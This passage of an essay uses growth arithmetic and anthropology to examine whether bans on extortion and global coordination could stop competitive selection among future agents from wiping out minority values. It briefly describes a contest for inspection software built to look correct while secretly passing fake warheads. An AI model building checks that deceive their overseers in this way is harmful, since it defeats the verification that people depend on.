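The agents that care most about stopping extortion may supply most of the resources for enforcement, and this can set them back as much, relative to other agents, as threateners would. Requiring every agent to contribute the same share of its resources fixes this. A 0.05% levy on everyone slows growth slightly but leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged.

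If agents with unfamiliar values attract more false accusations, wrongful fines of 0.05% a period would double A's remaining disadvantage. Letting enforcers keep the fines they collect, on the other hand, could allow agents that enjoy punishing others to grow faster than everyone else.

A ban on extortion can't be entirely neutral among values, because it is meant to make extortion unprofitable. Agents whose values lead them to extort will do worse than they would without the ban. That is acceptable if the enforcer penalizes agents only for what they do, but it becomes dangerous if the enforcer starts to treat their values as evidence of guilt.

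### Agents outside the ban

Selection can also continue between those who live under a ban and those who don't. Bostrom argues that a local power could control competition inside its borders, but if that control made it less productive, rivals that cared only about productivity would outgrow it. Selection would then resume among the powers themselves.

This argument applies less strongly to extortion than to the subsidies that Bostrom had in mind, because extortion wastes resources. Suppose outsiders lose 0.3% of their resources each period to one another's threats and to defences against them, while members of a federation use 0.1% on enforcement and lose nothing to threats. The federation then grows 0.2 percentage points faster each period. A ban that saves more resources than its enforcement uses can therefore spread, because groups that adopt it outgrow those that don't.

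Full protection may use more resources than it saves, though. If covering members with rare values takes another 0.3%, the federation grows more slowly than the outsiders, and its size relative to theirs halves in about 693 periods. It would then have a reason to abandon those members. Outsiders beyond the federation's reach could also extort its members, and the losses would again fall mainly on members with vulnerable values.

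### The human precedent

Some anthropologists think that early humans changed their own nature by punishing bullies together. Christopher Boehm argued that hunter-gatherers live in a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the most power belongs to an alliance instead of the strongest individual. Wrangham builds on this in *The Execution Hypothesis for the Evolution of a Morality of Fairness*, where he claims that from about 300,000 years ago, alliances of adult men held the power of life and death over everyone in their group. In his account, antisocial behaviour could be fatal, and over many generations this made people less inclined to it.

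The claim concerns reactive aggression, the hot-tempered response to provocation or frustration. Proactive aggression, such as an execution, is planned. The hypothesis is therefore consistent with a species that is unusually calm in everyday life but capable of organised killing.

Selection of this kind doesn't have to be strong to have a large effect. At 25 years per generation, 300,000 years is 12,000 generations. If hot-tempered people left only 0.05% fewer descendants in each generation, the growth model implies that their ratio to everyone else would fall by a factor of about 400 over that time.

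The main evidence is that humans resemble domesticated animals. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) starts from anatomical parallels between humans and domesticated mammals, which suggest stronger selection against reactive aggression in our species than in other species of *Homo*. Breeding experiments make the link plausible. Wilson recounts in *Group Selection in Every Way Except Using the Words* that breeders made silver foxes tame in only a few generations, and that a set of other physical and behavioural traits changed along with tameness. *Survival of the Friendliest* (Hare, 2017) reviews comparative, developmental, neurobiological and fossil research, and finds compelling evidence that these domestication traits, tolerance and the human ability to understand other minds are connected.

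But similar anatomy doesn't show what caused the selection. Hare describes selection for friendliness within the group, which could have worked through the advantages of cooperation as well as through executions. Wilson argues that Wrangham's account is really group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups with it do better than groups without it. If he is right, the precedent is less encouraging for a single worldwide authority, because competition between groups would have helped sustain the punishing coalitions, and such an authority would have no competitors.

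Reviewers have also objected to the weight Wrangham puts on killing. The *Times Higher Education* review of his book *The Goodness Paradox* complains that he makes execution the foundation of morality and passes over language, art and religion. It also notes that in his account, the same pressures that reduced reactive violence made people better at planning violence in groups.

That last point matters for future enforcers. Chimpanzees also make planned attacks in coalitions. *How Early Humans Handled Aggression* (Konner, 2019) describes how Wrangham watched parties of male chimpanzees at Kibale patrol their border and attack lone chimpanzees from neighbouring communities. On the execution hypothesis, human coalitions turned such violence against bullies but also used their power to advance their own interests. Under this hypothesis, they selected against the aggression that threatened them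 but kept the kind they used themselves.

If the hypothesis is true, collective punishment can change which dispositions spread, even without a state. It is much weaker evidence on whether punishment can protect targets' values. The selection acted on bullies, and the killing would also have favoured people who conformed to what the alliance wanted. Someone with unusual values might therefore have been safer under a tolerant bully.

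### Whether coordination can end the drift

Bostrom thinks that if unguided competition would eventually eliminate what we value, only a singleton could prevent that. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code that secured its own enforcement.

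He reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Agents could use error-correcting codes to prevent accidental changes when they copy themselves, but new kinds of agent could still arise through learning or new combinations of existing minds. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure and copy themselves as often as possible. The remaining option is to change agents' incentives through taxes, subsidies and law. The market won't do this on its own, because property rights may fail, values may drift, and everyone would rather leave it to others to preserve what they all value. A local power that tries it will fall behind.

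The argument makes a stronger case that coordination is necessary than that anyone can achieve it. Assadi is more doubtful. He considers an evolutionary future, in which competition leads the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they took over nearly everywhere.

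A world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence could each prevent such a future. If none of them exists, Assadi finds it hard to see what would. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

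With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 70% and 50%, the result is 21%. This is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to stop the competition. The formula also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. For extortion, the third probability should be higher, since strong defences don't stop value-destroying threats.

Coordination without a government does sometimes work. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit licences and divide the fishing area into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along one spot every day, so nobody had the best place for long. They policed the system themselves. This arrangement is close to what equal protection requires, but the fishers could watch each other and had roughly the same aims.

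Future agents might make up for the lack of such conditions by building machines together to enforce their agreements, but Assadi gives a reason for caution. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that appeared to work correctly but could be made to give false results. The winning program let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

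Assadi also points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a world state lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time that the Earth can support life. Bostrom responds to such doubts by arguing that political organisation has tended to grow larger over history, and that better surveillance or lie detection could make a singleton easier to form. These points provide little evidence about how long a singleton would last.

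Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race in which both sides would prefer to spend less, so an agreement helps everyone and coordination is a natural solution. The second is that some agents may value what others want to stop. His example is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and so has no reason to accept a slower race.

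Most extortion should fall in the same category as the arms race, since most agents would be better off without it. The exceptions are agents that expect to make threats but not receive them, and agents that enjoy the harm they threaten. Coordination can protect the other agents from these two kinds only through force or by preventing anyone from creating them.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint on agents like these, but the prospect frightens him. The controllers would need great foresight and would have to prevent harmful changes in values without preventing learning and growth. They might instead produce tyranny or stagnation. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. In that case, values might rise and fall in cycles instead of one kind winning permanently.

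One commenter on the talk thought the danger from outsiders was smaller, and put the chance that defence would have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%. Another warned that a small agent might be able to trigger a physical process that destroyed everything. If so, enforcement would have to reach every agent, however good ordinary defences were.

These disagreements are partly about whether coordination could be permanent, but even temporary coordination can be useful. Suppose a ban holds for 90 periods out of every 100 and collapses for the other ten. A's disadvantage is 0.05% while the ban holds and 0.5% while it doesn't, which averages 0.095%. The ratio of A to B then halves in about 730 periods, compared with 139 without a ban. If enforcement stopped 99% of the loss instead of 90% while the ban held, the ratio would take about 1,270 periods to halve. Preventing the collapses without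 improving enforcement would lengthen this to 1,386.
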